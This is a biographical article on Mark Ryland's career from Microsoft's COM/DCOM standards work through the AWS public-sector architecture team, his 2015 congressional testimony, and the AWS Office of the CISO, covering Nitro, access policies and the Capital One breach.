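# Mark Ryland: From Microsoft to the AWS Office of the CISO, and After

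## Law, Microsoft and a policy institute: Ryland's work before Amazon, to 2011

Mark Ryland is a lawyer turned software engineer who spent about 14 years at Amazon Web Services (AWS), mostly working with governments and on security. Since May 2026 he has been vice president of artificial intelligence at Istari Digital, which builds software for aerospace and defence, according to the company's *Former AWS Chief Solutions Architect for the Worldwide Public Sector to Lead* (2026).

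AWS is Amazon's cloud business. A cloud provider owns data centres and rents out computing, storage and software services over the internet. Customers start a machine when they need one, shut it down afterwards and pay for what they used. Ryland (2015) told a congressional subcommittee in *Testimony of Mark Ryland* that before cloud computing, an organisation either built its own infrastructure or signed a long contract for a fixed amount of capacity, so it paid for idle machines or worried about running short.

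A solutions architect is an engineer who helps customers design systems on a vendor's platform, usually as part of the sales organisation. Ryland built a team of them for AWS's public-sector customers. A chief information security officer, or CISO, is the executive responsible for an organisation's information security. Ryland later founded the AWS Office of the CISO, which speaks with customers on behalf of the security leadership, but he reported to the CISO and never held the post. Cloud companies also talk of shared responsibility, meaning that the provider secures the infrastructure and the customer secures what it builds and configures on it. For example, a customer that leaves a file store open to the public is responsible for the mistake, even though the provider owns the disks.

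### From philosophy and law to Microsoft

Ryland learned to program as a child in COBOL, a language for business software, when programs were still entered on punched cards. He then turned to philosophy and law. In *Mark Ryland*, an interview for Irish Tech News, he told Godsil (2024) that he loved both subjects even though he thought them impractical. He graduated from the University of San Diego and from Boalt Hall, the law school of the University of California, Berkeley, according to the speaker's introduction in *From Scopes to Dover*, Pew Research Center's transcript of a 2005 panel.

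After law school he clerked on the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, according to QCon New York's *Mark Ryland, Chief Solutions Architect, Amazon Web Services*, the fullest of his biographies for these years. A clerk is a junior lawyer who does research and drafting for a judge. He then practised for three years at the Washington office of Latham & Watkins, a large commercial firm. No biography gives a date for the clerkship, but three years of practice before 1991 would place it in the late 1980s.

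Personal computers arrived while Ryland was in law school, and he went back to programming as a hobby, learning from books and early machines. Microsoft hired him in 1991, when he was 31 and had no formal technical training. His first post was senior architectural engineer at Microsoft Federal Systems, where he led a team of engineers. Irish Tech News describes the job as a technical role in a sales organisation and a forerunner of the solutions architect, so his work at AWS twenty years later was closer to this first job than the titles suggest.

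Ryland made up for the training he lacked by questioning people who had it. He recalls asking network engineers why a certain protocol was not routable, meaning its messages could not pass from one network to another. The engineers had to explain what the protocol lacked, and Ryland learned the principle from their answer. He thinks they also came to understand their own systems better, though only his account supports this.

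### COM, DCOM and the 1996 paper

Ryland moved from Federal Systems into software engineering and "technical evangelism", the industry's name for persuading outside programmers to build on a company's technology. His biographies list Windows NT 4.0; Cairo, an ambitious Windows project that Microsoft never shipped as a finished product; and COM and DCOM. He wrote a piece about COM and DCOM that shows how he thought.

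The Component Object Model (COM) was Microsoft's set of rules for letting one piece of software use another without depending on how the other was written. A component, such as a spreadsheet chart, offers one or more interfaces. An interface is a fixed list of functions, with the exact form of the data that each one takes and returns. To display the chart, a word processor gets the interface and calls its functions. The two programs can come from different companies and be written in different programming languages. OLE, the Windows feature that let people put a live spreadsheet inside a document, was built on COM.

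Distributed COM, or DCOM, let programs make the same call across a network. *DCOM and CORBA Side by Side*, a technical comparison of the two main systems of the period, describes it as a layer on top of an existing method called remote procedure call, or RPC. The calling program deals with a local stand-in for the distant component. The stand-in packs the data into a message, a step called marshaling, and sends it. Code on the other machine unpacks the message, calls the real component and returns the result by the same route. To the programmer, it looks much like an ordinary call inside one computer. The rival system, CORBA, did a similar job. The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry consortium, owned the CORBA specification, and several companies sold their own versions of it.

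By 1996 both camps were interested in the web, which then consisted mostly of servers sending pages to browsers. The World Wide Web Consortium, the web's standards body, had been following distributed objects since its founding, according to W3C (1996). In June 1996 it held a workshop with the OMG in Boston, and Ryland, by then program manager for OLE and COM, sent a position paper.

Ryland (1996) opened *Distributed Components and the Web* by making fun of his own thesis. Everyone who works on distributed objects is sure that the web needs them, he wrote, and people in dozens of other fields are equally sure about whatever they are building, because they are all afraid that the web will make it irrelevant. He then gave a fairly modest reason for thinking his own field might be right. A general-purpose RPC system serves most programmers who create new protocols better than writing their own,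 because they lack the skill or the time to beat it, though a skilled network programmer with enough time always will. Such a system also suits programs in which a form on the user's screen keeps exchanging small messages with a database. He estimated that these programs made up about 80% of what was then being built for the internet and 95% for companies' internal networks, though the figures read like guesses.

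The paper is mainly about changes to interfaces. Object systems are usually built by developers who can cooperate, so if one of them changes an interface, the group can update every program that depends on it. Nobody can do this in mass-market software, because the people who use an interface don't know one another and never will. Distributed systems have the same problem, and the web is both mass-market and distributed.

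Ryland argued that version numbers, the obvious remedy, would not solve the problem. Even if every programmer checked the number before calling anything, or the system checked it using a number built into the reference that one program passes to another, nobody would be there to decide what the next number is. Anyone may extend the interface, so its versions do not follow a single sequence. As an illustration, two companies might both start from version 3 of a printing interface. One adds colour, the other adds double-sided printing, and each calls the result version 4. A program written for the colour printer could then find the other company's version 4 and call a function that does not exist.

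For this reason he preferred "components" to "objects". He used "components" to mean objects that their makers have hardened to survive uncoordinated change. He wrote that "only component systems stand a chance of helping the Web" and that plain objects might leave it in a bigger mess than before.

The paper does not explain how to do the hardening, but COM already had a method. Each interface had a 128-bit identifier, long enough that developers could generate their own with practically no risk of a clash, so no central office had to assign them. A published interface was never supposed to change. Anyone who wanted to extend it published a new interface alongside it under a new identifier, and a calling program could check which identifiers a component supported. In the printing example, the two extensions would have different identifiers, so one could not be mistaken for the other. This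 solves the naming problem but not the harder one, since someone still has to write code for both colour and double-sided printing if a program is to use both. The distinction also favoured the product that Ryland managed.

Programmers were already extending web servers and browsers, for example with Java applets and Microsoft's own ActiveX controls, and the natural next step seemed to be to connect server and browser directly through DCOM or CORBA's protocol. That would add a second protocol beside HTTP, the one that carries web pages. Ryland wrote that he could not tell whether this step looked obvious because it was better or because it was "simply self-preserving" for people who had built such systems. He conceded that straightforward improvements to HTTP could in principle carry all the same traffic, and might even work better than gateways between incompatible object systems. This was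 an unusual admission for a product manager to make in writing at a workshop full of competitors. He was more critical of CORBA, which he called a "Platonic (socialist?) ideal", and he pointed out that its various commercial versions already needed gateways to communicate with one another.

He distinguished scripts, which a server sends to run on the user's machine, from agents, which a user sends to run on the server. These agents were simply code that moved between machines, unrelated to artificial intelligence. He admitted that moving code this way raised security questions but did not explore them, though security later became his field. He also listed security among the things that object systems still lacked, with the joke "what's that?" He gave more space to transactions, an old mainframe technique in which a group of steps either all take effect or all get undone. He argued that if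 every component from the desktop to the database worked that way, programmers could throw out much of the code they write to cope with partial failures.

### The standards group and the departure in 2000

The paper hardly addresses who controls the specification, which matters when outsiders must build on the technology. In July 1996, a month after the workshop, Microsoft (1996) announced that it would transfer ActiveX, including COM and DCOM, to an independent standards body in which it would be one member among many. The president of the Burton Group, the analyst firm that was to run the first meeting, explained that these were not vendor-independent solutions as long as Microsoft alone owned and controlled them.

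In August 1998, after the announcement, advisers to the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs communications and computing for the US military, still rejected DCOM, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft's specs development procedures cause DISA advisers to say no to DCOM* (1998). Anyone could download and study CORBA's definitions, but Microsoft developed DCOM in private, so outsiders could not judge how stable its internal interfaces were. A sudden change might disrupt battlefield systems already in service. Ryland's paper had raised a similar concern, but about thousands of developers making uncoordinated changes rather than a single company.

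In these years Ryland started and ran what his biographies call the first standards organisation at Microsoft, as director of standards strategy. National Cryptologic Foundation's *Mark Ryland* names it the Standards Strategy Group. Such a group typically helps a company decide which of its own specifications to offer to outside bodies and which outside specifications to adopt. The biographies don't list what this group submitted or negotiated, and they all seem to be based on text that Ryland supplied, so his part in any particular standard is hard to establish.

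SOAP, the Simple Object Access Protocol, is the most likely candidate, since his biographies list it among his projects. It let programs call one another by exchanging messages in XML, a text format that any system could read, usually over HTTP. This resembles the alternative to DCOM that Ryland had conceded in 1996. In May 2000 Microsoft (2000) reported that the World Wide Web Consortium had acknowledged its submission of the specification. Ten other companies joined the submission, including IBM and IONA Technologies, a CORBA vendor whose chief technical officer had argued for CORBA at a consortium symposium in 1996. The announcement does not mention Ryland, who left Microsoft that September.

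The next few years are the least documented. His biographies consistently list him as chief technology officer (CTO) of two start-ups, and the National Cryptologic Foundation's version also lists him as a co-founder.

 

None of them names either company. The only firm named is AMDG Systems, a standards consultancy that Ryland set up in 2000. Christendom College mentioned it around 2002, when he joined the college's board. The college described AMDG as a consulting firm and Ryland as its president, not its CTO, so it may well be a third venture. The Catholic Information Center's *Mark Ryland*, from 2026, says only that he "led engineering efforts" at the two start-ups.

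### The Discovery Institute and the Dover school board

Ryland's later biographies also list him as a former vice president and Washington director of a "Seattle-based" policy group or think tank, which they don't name. The transcript published by the Pew Research Center identifies it as the Discovery Institute, which the panel's moderator called the chief sponsor of the intelligent design movement. Intelligent design holds that some features of living things are too complex to have arisen by chance variation and natural selection, and point to a designer. The National Academy of Sciences stated in 1999 that it is not science (Education Week, 2004). In October 2004 the school board of Dover, Pennsylvania, adopted a policy that required biology students to hear about gaps in evolutionary theory and about intelligent design as an alternative. Parents sued, arguing that the policy breached the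 US Constitution's Establishment Clause, which bars government from establishing a religion.

At the Pew panel, days before the trial opened in September 2005, Ryland said that the institute had advised the Dover board against the policy. He said it wanted schools to teach the evidence for and against Darwin's theory but not to mandate intelligent design, which would invite this kind of lawsuit. He also argued that teaching design was not unconstitutional in itself, because a school board member with no religious commitments could find the scientific evidence for it persuasive, and such a member would have no sectarian motive.

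Richard Thompson, whose Thomas More Law Center was defending the Dover board, challenged Ryland's account of the institute's position on 21 October at a forum of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The transcript comes from *Discovery Institute and Thomas More Law Center Squabble in AEI Forum* (2005), by the National Center for Science Education, which campaigns against teaching intelligent design in science classes. Ryland said that he had met the Dover board in person, and that the institute had never encouraged schools to take up the issue. Thompson answered by reading from a guidebook co-written by Stephen Meyer, who directed the institute's Center for Science and Culture. It stated that school boards had the authority "to permit, and even encourage" teaching about design. Thompson also complained that witnesses connected with the institute had withdrawn too late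 for the defence to replace them. Ryland declined to argue over his colleagues' conduct. He replied that teaching design was plainly constitutional in itself, but that the Dover case might depend on the board's actual motives. Thompson did not dispute that Ryland had advised against the policy, but the guidebook undercuts the broader claim that the institute had never encouraged anyone. Cavanagh (2006) reported in *Dover's New School Board Prepares to Scrap District's Disputed Policy* that the federal judge had in December forbidden the district to require that students be introduced to intelligent design, and that a newly elected board was ready to enforce the ruling. The judge also found that intelligent design is not science, which went well beyond the question of motive.

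### Return to Microsoft, 2008 to 2011

According to the Institute for the Study of Nature's *Brief biography of Mark Ryland*, Ryland kept up his interest in the philosophy behind the dispute and led the founding of the institute in January 2007. It was a forum for approaches to science that draw on Aristotle, and he ran it part-time as president.

In 2008 he went back to Microsoft as its National Standards Officer for the United States, returning to the subject he had left eight years before. He later switched to engineering, as a principal program manager in the team that built identity and access systems, which check who a user is and control what that user may do. QCon New York lists three products he worked on, including Active Directory and the Office 365 directory. Many organisations use Active Directory to keep their list of users and machines and to check employees' passwords when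 they log in. The Office 365 directory did the same job for customers who rented office software from Microsoft over the internet.

The third, the Azure Access Control Service, handled users whom an application's owner had never registered. A user signed in with an outside provider, such as an employer's directory, which issued a signed digital statement of who the user was. The service checked the signature and issued its own statement in a form the application understood. The application needed to trust only this service, however many outside directories its users came from. Ryland had written in 1996 about software whose makers could not coordinate, and the service addressed the same difficulty among organisations and their lists of users.

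Identity systems matter more once a company's programs run on somebody else's machines, because a locked server room no longer keeps strangers out. Ryland's second stint at Microsoft lasted about three years, and he left for AWS in September 2011.

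## Building the AWS public-sector architecture team, 2011 to early 2018

At AWS, Ryland led the technical staff of Worldwide Public Sector, the company's sales organisation for governments, schools and non-profits. He reported to the organisation's vice president, according to QCon New York. He ran the team of solutions architects and passed customers' requirements to the company's engineering, security and compliance teams. By 2015 he also ran professional services engineers, who do the implementation work that architects mostly advise on.

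Two 2025 biographies, from the National Cryptologic Foundation and the computer security podcast KBKAST's *From AWS re:Invent 2025*, describe Ryland as the team's founder. But in *AWS Security Profiles*, an AWS Security Blog interview from his eighth year at the company, he said he built the team "from five people when I joined" to many hundreds. The later biographies may call him the founder because the team was so small when he joined. His own account is more specific and fits his 2015 biography, according to which he joined the public-sector organisation as chief architect. He stayed for about six and a half years and moved to AWS Security in early 2018.

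### The $3,000 deal

Many of the salespeople and architects on the team came from companies that sold hardware or software licences. Ryland told KBKAST that sellers at such companies courted a customer until it signed, say, a $30 million database contract, then celebrated and lost interest. At AWS, the team would win a big deal, ask how much it had brought in during the first month, and hear "$3,000". The customer had not committed to spending a fixed amount and could leave, so the team earned more only if the customer found more uses for the service.

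Ryland told Irish Tech News that AWS's architects were long-term partners who provided free consulting and education. AWS could afford to give away their time because such advice pays for itself when revenue depends on use.

Ryland gave the $3,000 figure from memory as an illustration and named no customer. His point that the new billing aligned the seller's interests with the buyer's is about half right. A seller paid by the month has a good reason to care whether the customer's system works. But it also earns money from machines that customers forget to switch off, and a customer that has spent years writing software around one provider's services can't leave as easily as it could in the first month. Ryland conceded in the same interview that some lock-in survives in the industry, though he was referring to older technology.

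### Security questions and the 2012 talk

Government buyers worried less about cost than about security. "All they wanted to talk about was security," Ryland told Irish Tech News, and the job required him to become a security specialist. He thought the term "public cloud" added to their worries because it sounds like a place anyone can enter, whereas an AWS customer's systems are closed to outsiders until the customer opens them. For sensitive work, he could also offer GovCloud, a separate AWS region for the US government. He told Federal News Network that AWS built and ran it to meet US arms export rules.

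Ryland's identity work at Microsoft had prepared him for part of this job. Ryland and Shams (2012) presented *Securing the Cloud* at the QCon software conference in New York, teaching programmers how to control who can do what in AWS and which machines can reach one another. Khawaja Shams was a cloud architect at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, an AWS customer.

The first half covered identity and access management. When someone starts a machine or deletes a file in AWS, Amazon's systems check the request against written policies. Each policy allows or denies a named action on a named resource, and can include conditions such as the time of day or the requester's network address. The example on the slides let a user see the names of all the file stores in an account but read and write files in only one. If several policies apply to a request, a single "deny" blocks it. The policies don't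 control logins to the operating system or application on a rented machine, which the customer has to secure separately.

Programs also need permissions, for example when a program on a rented machine has to fetch a file from a store. If the programmer writes a permanent key into the code, anyone who copies the code has the key. The talk introduced a new alternative called roles for instances. The customer assigns a role to the machine, AWS issues temporary credentials for that role, and the program attaches them to each request, so the code contains no key.

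The second half was about networks. On the original AWS network, each machine took a private address from one large pool that all customers shared, so different customers' machines were intermixed, and a machine's address changed after a restart. Customers kept unwanted traffic out with security groups, lists of the incoming connections a machine will accept. The newer Virtual Private Cloud gave each customer its own network, with up to 65,536 addresses and no overlap with anyone else's. The customer divided it into sections and decided which of them, if any, could reach the internet. The customer could also restrict outgoing traffic, which makes it harder for an intruder to send stolen data out.

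An agency could also connect this private network to its own data centre by an encrypted link and give the machines no public addresses. Its staff would then reach the machines as if they were in the building. Ryland and Shams used the conference hotel, the New York Marriott, as a stand-in for the customer's premises and invited the audience to join the wireless network and try the link. This was a practical answer to a government buyer's worries, but it depended on the buyer's staff setting the controls correctly.

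### The 2015 testimony

In 2013 AWS won a $600 million contract with the Central Intelligence Agency to provide cloud services to all 17 US intelligence agencies, and the service opened the following year. Civilian agencies were slower to adopt cloud services, according to Nextgov's *If the Intelligence Community Can Do Cloud, Why Can’t The Rest* (2015). On 22 September 2015 the information technology subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a hearing on the subject at the University of Texas at San Antonio, and Ryland testified for AWS.

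Ryland was a vendor arguing for a bigger market, as was much of the panel. The House Oversight Committee's *The State of the Cloud* (2015) lists five witnesses, three of them from the cloud companies AWS, Rackspace and VMware. The fourth represented the university, whose cloud institute had started with over $9 million in donations from Rackspace and other technology companies, according to San Antonio Report. Only Mark Kneidinger of the Department of Homeland Security represented the agencies that were supposed to buy cloud services.

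Ryland opened his case with two figures from the committee's hearing notice. The federal government spent more than $80 billion a year on IT, and over 70% of that went to legacy systems, the old ones that agencies keep running. He added that this came to more than half a trillion dollars in a decade, which matches the two figures if spending was the same every year. Some of that money was surely wasted, but the total doesn't measure the waste, because cloud systems also cost money to run.

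Ryland took his adoption figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Across the seven agencies in GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2014), cloud services made up 2% of budgeted IT spending in 2014, up from 1% two years earlier. The share ranged from 1% at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to 6% at Treasury. GAO also found that the agencies had saved about $96 million, but from only 22 of their 101 cloud services. Officials said they had bought some of the others to improve a service rather than to save money, and that the cost of new or better services had sometimes used up the savings. Ryland promised "substantial cost savings" and left GAO's finding about the limited savings out of his written testimony.

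The success stories came from AWS. In the most striking one, the Food and Drug Administration received 100,000 handwritten reports of harmful drug effects a year. Ryland testified that the agency used AWS to turn them into machine-readable data with 99.7% accuracy, and cut the cost from $29 to $0.25 a page. He gave no source or method for the figures. Much of the saving presumably came from replacing manual data entry, and good software on the agency's own machines might have done the same.

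The example is also hard to reconcile with the audit. If every report were a single page, the FDA would save about $2.9 million a year. The FDA belongs to HHS, and HealthExec's *HHS budget allocates 1% to cloud computing* puts the auditors' total savings for the whole department at $1.19 million, from four of its 36 cloud services. The project may have started too late for the audit, or covered only some of the reports. Either way, the drop from $29 to $0.25 is a vendor's best-case figure, and the auditors' figures are a better guide to what a typical agency could expect.

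### Was the cloud safer?

Ryland argued that security, which agencies treated as a reason to stay out of the cloud, was a reason to move to it. He relied on an article by Roger Baker, a former chief information officer of the Department of Veterans Affairs. Baker had pointed to the government's own security audits, which kept finding missing patches and unsupported software in federal data centres. A large cloud provider has newer equipment, sets up its machines automatically and identically, and patches them all promptly. It can also hire security engineers more easily, and a serious breach could ruin its business.

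This is a good argument about the provider's share of the work, but Ryland overstated it when he answered questions. FedScoop's *Cloud companies to agencies* quoted him as saying, "Threats don't exist when it's updated all the time." Nextgov reported that he said this about advanced persistent threats, skilled intruders who stay hidden in a network for a long time. The claim is wrong in either version. Updates close known holes in software, but an intruder who has a stolen password or finds a file store that its owner left open doesn't need a hole. Ryland had spent an hour in 2012 teaching programmers to prevent such mistakes.

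Will Hurd, the subcommittee's chairman, asked Ryland why other agencies could not do what the intelligence agencies had done. Ryland replied that the same reasoning applied to them, and that nobody would expect spies to compromise on security. The precedent is weaker than it sounds, because AWS had built a cloud for the intelligence agencies, while a civilian agency would usually share infrastructure with other customers. Faster patching also does not resolve the worry Kneidinger described, which was that agencies remained responsible for protecting their data and wanted to see enough of the provider's security to know they were meeting that duty.

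### What Ryland asked for, and what Congress did

Ryland asked Congress to strengthen FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which assesses the security of cloud services before agencies use them. An outside firm tests each service, and then either a single agency or a panel called the Joint Authorization Board decides whether to authorise it. Ryland complained that the board was slow and that the programme's office repeated the testing firms' work. He wanted individual agencies to do more of the authorising, as HHS had done for AWS. He also wanted Congress to bar agencies from considering any cloud service without a completed assessment. That would have protected agencies from careless suppliers and also shut out competitors that had not yet completed the process, as AWS had.

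Ryland made his request about budgets because agencies were used to buying equipment with a large sum up front, which did not fit pay-as-you-go billing. He proposed working capital funds, which an agency can carry over from one year to the next and draw on as bills come in.

He also asked Congress to require agencies to assess whether each IT investment was suitable for the cloud. GAO had recommended such assessments after finding that the seven agencies had not considered the cloud for about 67% of their investments. Most of these were old systems, which the agencies planned to assess only when they were due for replacement.

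In July 2016 Hurd and Robin Kelly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, introduced a bill that touched on all of this. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MOVE IT Act* (2016) would have required authorisation before an agency stored data with a cloud provider, recommended time limits of no more than six months for authorisations, and set up a working capital fund in every large agency. It also would have directed the White House budget office to assess opportunities for cloud computing. One passage closely matches draft language in Ryland's testimony, but he had copied that language from bills the House had already passed, so the match is not evidence that he influenced this one. The bill does not mention him by name.

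The working capital funds became law first, when President Trump signed the Modernizing Government Technology Act on 12 December 2017, according to FedTech's *How the MGT Act Will Spur Agencies' IT Investments in 2018* (2017). The Act, as reproduced in U.S. Congress (2024), allows but does not require the head of a large agency to create a fund. The agency can use the money to move old systems to commercial cloud services, and must commit it within three years after the year of deposit or return the remainder to the Treasury. It can also move money into the fund from the upkeep of old systems, but only under the existing rules for moving appropriated money. The Act also set up a central fund from which agencies can borrow for modernisation, normally repaying within five years. ITIF (2022), a technology policy think tank, found only a handful of departments and agencies using such funds.

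FedRAMP took longer. It rested on a 2011 memorandum from the budget office until December 2022, when President Biden signed the FedRAMP Authorization Act. *FedRAMP Codified* (2023), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, highlights the Act's "presumption of adequacy", which requires other agencies to presume that a service's security is adequate once one agency has authorised it. This addresses duplication between agencies, whereas Ryland had complained about duplication between the programme's office and the testing firms. According to FedRAMP's page about the Act, the budget office replaced the programme in July 2024 with a new one of the same name. The Act's provisions expire in December 2027 unless Congress renews them.

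The requirement to review every investment for cloud use remained mostly a budget office policy, in place since 2012, three years before Ryland asked Congress to put it into law. All seven agencies eventually satisfied GAO that they had acted on its main recommendation. Treasury, however, never set dates for reviewing the old systems it had skipped. It told the auditors in 2018 that it considered the cloud only when it was about to replace, redevelop or retire a system, the practice GAO had criticised in 2014. GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2019), a wider audit of 16 agencies, found that 12 had each left at least ten investments unassessed. From fiscal year 2023 the budget office no longer asked agencies to report on these reviews, and GAO closed its recommendations to the Defense, Education, Justice and Health departments as not implemented.

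## Founding and running the Office of the CISO, 2018 to 2023

In early 2018, Ryland left an organisation of many hundreds of people to run what he described to the AWS Security Blog as "a much smaller team". He was using the title of director, Office of the CISO, by July, when the technology video channel theCUBE (2018) interviewed him in New York. The National Cryptologic Foundation says he ran the office until 2023, but Istari Digital says he held the post for eight years.

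### Standing in for the CISO

AWS needed the office because too many customers wanted to talk to Steve Schmidt, its CISO. "There's only one of him, and there are a few of us," Ryland said in 2019. He said anyone who asked for Schmidt would very likely deal with Ryland or his team along the way.

The fullest description of the work comes from a speaker biography published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Ryland reported to Schmidt and led a worldwide team of security architects, who taught customers how AWS builds and operates its platform and how to use it to improve their own security. The team also collected customers' security and compliance requirements and pressed AWS's engineering teams to prioritize them. It supported a CISO Advisory Council, which met twice a year, and various regional groups.

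The office was too small to speak to all of AWS's customers, so it also worked through specialists elsewhere in the company. It helped lead the Security and Compliance Technical Field Community, an internal network of solutions architects, consultants and account managers who knew the subject. Ryland's team taught them how to discuss security with customers and relied on them to report what customers needed. Many of them did the kind of job he had been hiring for since 2011. He also had internal projects to share information among AWS Security, the teams that build AWS's services and the security team at Amazon.com.

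Merritt Baer, a principal in the office, told the AWS Security Blog in 2021 that she advised customers' executives and helped lead a working group on ransomware, a problem she had raised in her job interview. She was also "building the business case" for AWS to offer longer free trials of its security products. That phrase suggests that the office had to persuade the product teams rather than instruct them. Neither she nor Ryland said how many customer requests became products, so the office's influence is hard to measure.

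In the AWS article *Zero Trust architectures*, Ryland and his colleague Quint Van Deman explained a fashionable term that customers kept asking about. Zero Trust means that a system should not trust a person or program merely because it is inside the company's network. Ryland and Van Deman argued that network barriers remain useful alongside identity checks, and that strict adherence to the idea is not always worthwhile. Their best example was AWS itself. When its Auto Scaling service needs to start another machine for a customer, it takes on a role the customer has granted, receives short-term credentials and signs its request. The service that starts machines then checks that request as it would anyone else's. The second half of the article is more promotional and recommends about a dozen AWS products.

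### Who was the CISO?

Schmidt later became chief security officer of Amazon. His deputy, CJ Moses, succeeded him at AWS in January 2022 according to Dark Reading's *CJ Moses*, or in February according to AWS. Moses said he relied on Ryland's office to keep up contact with customers while he worked out how much of his own time to spend on it. Chris Betz, previously CISO at Capital One, took over in August 2023, according to AWS. Amy Herzog replaced him in June 2025, as IT Brew's *AWS doubles down on IAM and network protection capabilities at re:Inforce* (2025) reported.

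Ryland is not on this list, but a biography on the website of the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, wrongly states that he works for AWS "as Chief Information Security Officer". A nearly identical biography from the SANS Institute, a security training company, states that he "works for the Chief Information Security Officer of AWS". Someone probably changed a few words while adapting the text. The Federalist Society notes that speakers usually supply their own biographies and that it does not edit them, so the error may not be its own.

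### Nitro

In June 2019 AWS held its first security conference, re:Inforce, in Boston, and Ryland gave a talk on Nitro, the system underlying the machines AWS rents to customers. AWS had finished Nitro's basic design in 2017, before he joined the security team, so he was explaining other engineers' work. Bean, Ryland and colleagues later contributed to a whitepaper on Nitro's security.

Most rented machines are virtual. A program called a hypervisor divides one physical server's processor and memory among several customers, so that each seems to have a separate computer. Each virtual machine also needs disks and network connections, which other software has to imitate. In Xen, the first system AWS used, this was done by a privileged copy of an operating system called domain 0, or dom0. It ran on the same processor as the customers' programs and competed with them for processor time. People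 could also log in to dom0, and anyone who took control of it could potentially reach every virtual machine on the server.

AWS moved dom0's jobs one by one onto separate cards inside the server, each with its own processor, until dom0 was no longer needed. AWS's *The Nitro System journey* dates the first server type without it to 2017. The finished system has three main parts, according to AWS (2024). The cards handle storage, networking and overall control. A security chip makes sure the server starts with genuine software and protects its firmware from unauthorised changes. A very small hypervisor remains on the main board and shares out processor and memory. Ryland joked that the main board, despite its expensive Intel hardware, had become the "customer workload co-processor", because a Nitro controller now controlled the server.

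WWT's *Security Benefits of AWS Nitro Based Architecture*, by an engineer who attended the conference, follows a request to attach a disk to a running machine:

1. The customer's request goes through AWS's systems to the Nitro controller on the right server.
2. The controller sends a command to the storage card.
3. The card presents the disk to the main board as if someone had just plugged in a physical drive, and the customer's machine detects it.

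The main board has no connection to AWS's own network. The storage card also encrypts the data and keeps the key in its own memory, which the main board cannot access. Commands travel in one direction only. The controller waits for authenticated instructions and never opens an outside connection, and the hypervisor waits for the controller. If either initiated communication, AWS would know that something was wrong.

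Nobody can log in to the host server, not even AWS's most senior administrators. Administrators can send it only a limited set of logged commands, none of which can read a customer's data. AWS acknowledges that when a subtle fault appears, engineers can't examine the live server and sometimes have to reproduce the problem on test hardware with the customer's help. Ryland told Irish Tech News that AWS made a similar choice in not sharing processor cores or physical memory between customers, although sharing would be more efficient.

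Customers can't inspect any of this. In late 2022 AWS hired the British security consultancy NCC Group to review the design, and *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) presents the results. Liguori writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that NCC "found no gaps" that would undermine AWS's claims. AWS paid for the review, and a design review can't establish that every server in use matches the design. Still, few companies would let outsiders examine their data centres this closely and publish the findings. AWS (2026) has since added a mathematical proof of correctness to its case that customers are isolated from one another.

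### Access rules and declared states

Nitro protects customers from AWS's staff and from other customers, but not from their own mistakes. Large companies make more of these mistakes because they may have hundreds of AWS accounts, each with its own administrators and access policies.

Service control policies let a central security team set limits for all of those accounts at once. According to AWS's *How to use service control policies to set permission guardrails across accounts*, they set the maximum permissions available in an account but grant none themselves. If a policy forbids an action, even an administrator with full permissions in that account can't take it. In March 2019, AWS (2019) began allowing rules to name particular resources or include conditions. Ryland's example was a rule that stopped everyone except one special role from attaching an internet gateway, which connects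 a private network to the internet.

He exaggerated when he described the improved policies as "as expressive as" AWS's ordinary access policies. The new elements worked only in deny rules, and AWS did not support the full language until September 2025 (AWS, 2025). He admitted that he was on the periphery of this work.

Ryland claims a larger part in declarative policies, which AWS launched on 1 December 2024 (*Amazon Web Services announces declarative policies*, 2024). He summed up the idea behind them as "Make this true and keep it true." He told Irish Tech News that he had co-conceived the policies and that several teams had spent years building them. AWS's launch post does not mention him, so the claim rests on his word.

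Suppose a company with 300 AWS accounts wants to keep its private networks unreachable from the internet. The security team could use a service control policy to stop everyone outside the network team from attaching an internet gateway. When a developer tries to attach one, AWS checks the request against the policy and refuses it.

But the rule applies only to requests, so a gateway that is already attached keeps working. The rule also exempts AWS's own services when they act through the special roles that customers grant them, as Auto Scaling does. If AWS adds a new way to open a network to the internet, the rule won't cover it until someone updates the rule. ABSA, a South African bank quoted in AWS's *Simplify governance with declarative policies*, had this problem and needed to revise its controls for every new function or feature. Ryland had raised a similar concern in 1996 about programs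 that depend on interfaces other people keep extending.

With a declarative policy, the team instead turns on a setting that blocks incoming internet traffic across the whole company. AWS (2024) had introduced the setting two weeks before the launch. The networking service enforces it directly, no matter who made the request or which function they used. Last year's gateway stays attached, but incoming traffic can no longer pass through it. A new account gets the same setting when it joins the company. If the team removes the policy, each account goes back to its previous setting, according to AWS's *Declarative policies*.

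The drawback is that customers can declare only the settings AWS supports. At launch, AWS supported a handful of settings in three services, while access rules cover a far wider range of actions. "Keep it true" also describes the internet block better than it describes some of the other settings. For instance, a policy that allows only approved system images stops people from starting new machines with unapproved images but does not delete the machines they already have.

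### "Almost every case"

Ryland predicted in the 2019 interview that within about five years people would see the cloud as safer "in almost every case" than an organisation's own data centre. This went further than his 2015 testimony, which had relied mainly on prompt patching and the provider's greater resources. He now added Nitro and automation. A cloud customer doesn't have to run everything "from the concrete floor up to the application", and since software controls the whole environment, the customer can write programs to check it. In SiliconANGLE's *Can cloud providers keep sky from falling on cybersecurity?* (2019), he said that some security frameworks had as many as 250 controls. If the provider took over part of that work, the customer's specialists could concentrate on their applications.

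He conceded that an organisation could build something just as secure if it spent "a ton of money". He also said that the customer's remaining responsibility was "still significant", though "a little bit of care" was enough to improve on what it had before. His only evidence was that customers consistently told AWS they felt safer once they had used the cloud. This is evidence of their confidence, and it comes from the company that sold them the service.

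About a month later, on 29 July 2019, Capital One announced that an intruder had taken the personal data of about 100 million people in the United States and six million in Canada. The bank kept the data on AWS, where it had misconfigured a firewall running on a rented machine. The intruder, a former AWS engineer, tricked the firewall into sending requests on her behalf, a technique called server-side request forgery. She used it to reach the metadata service, an internal address where a machine collects the temporary credentials for its role. Ryland had taught programmers to use such roles in 2012, but the bank had given this one too many permissions. The role could list and read the files in any of the bank's data stores, according to Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019).

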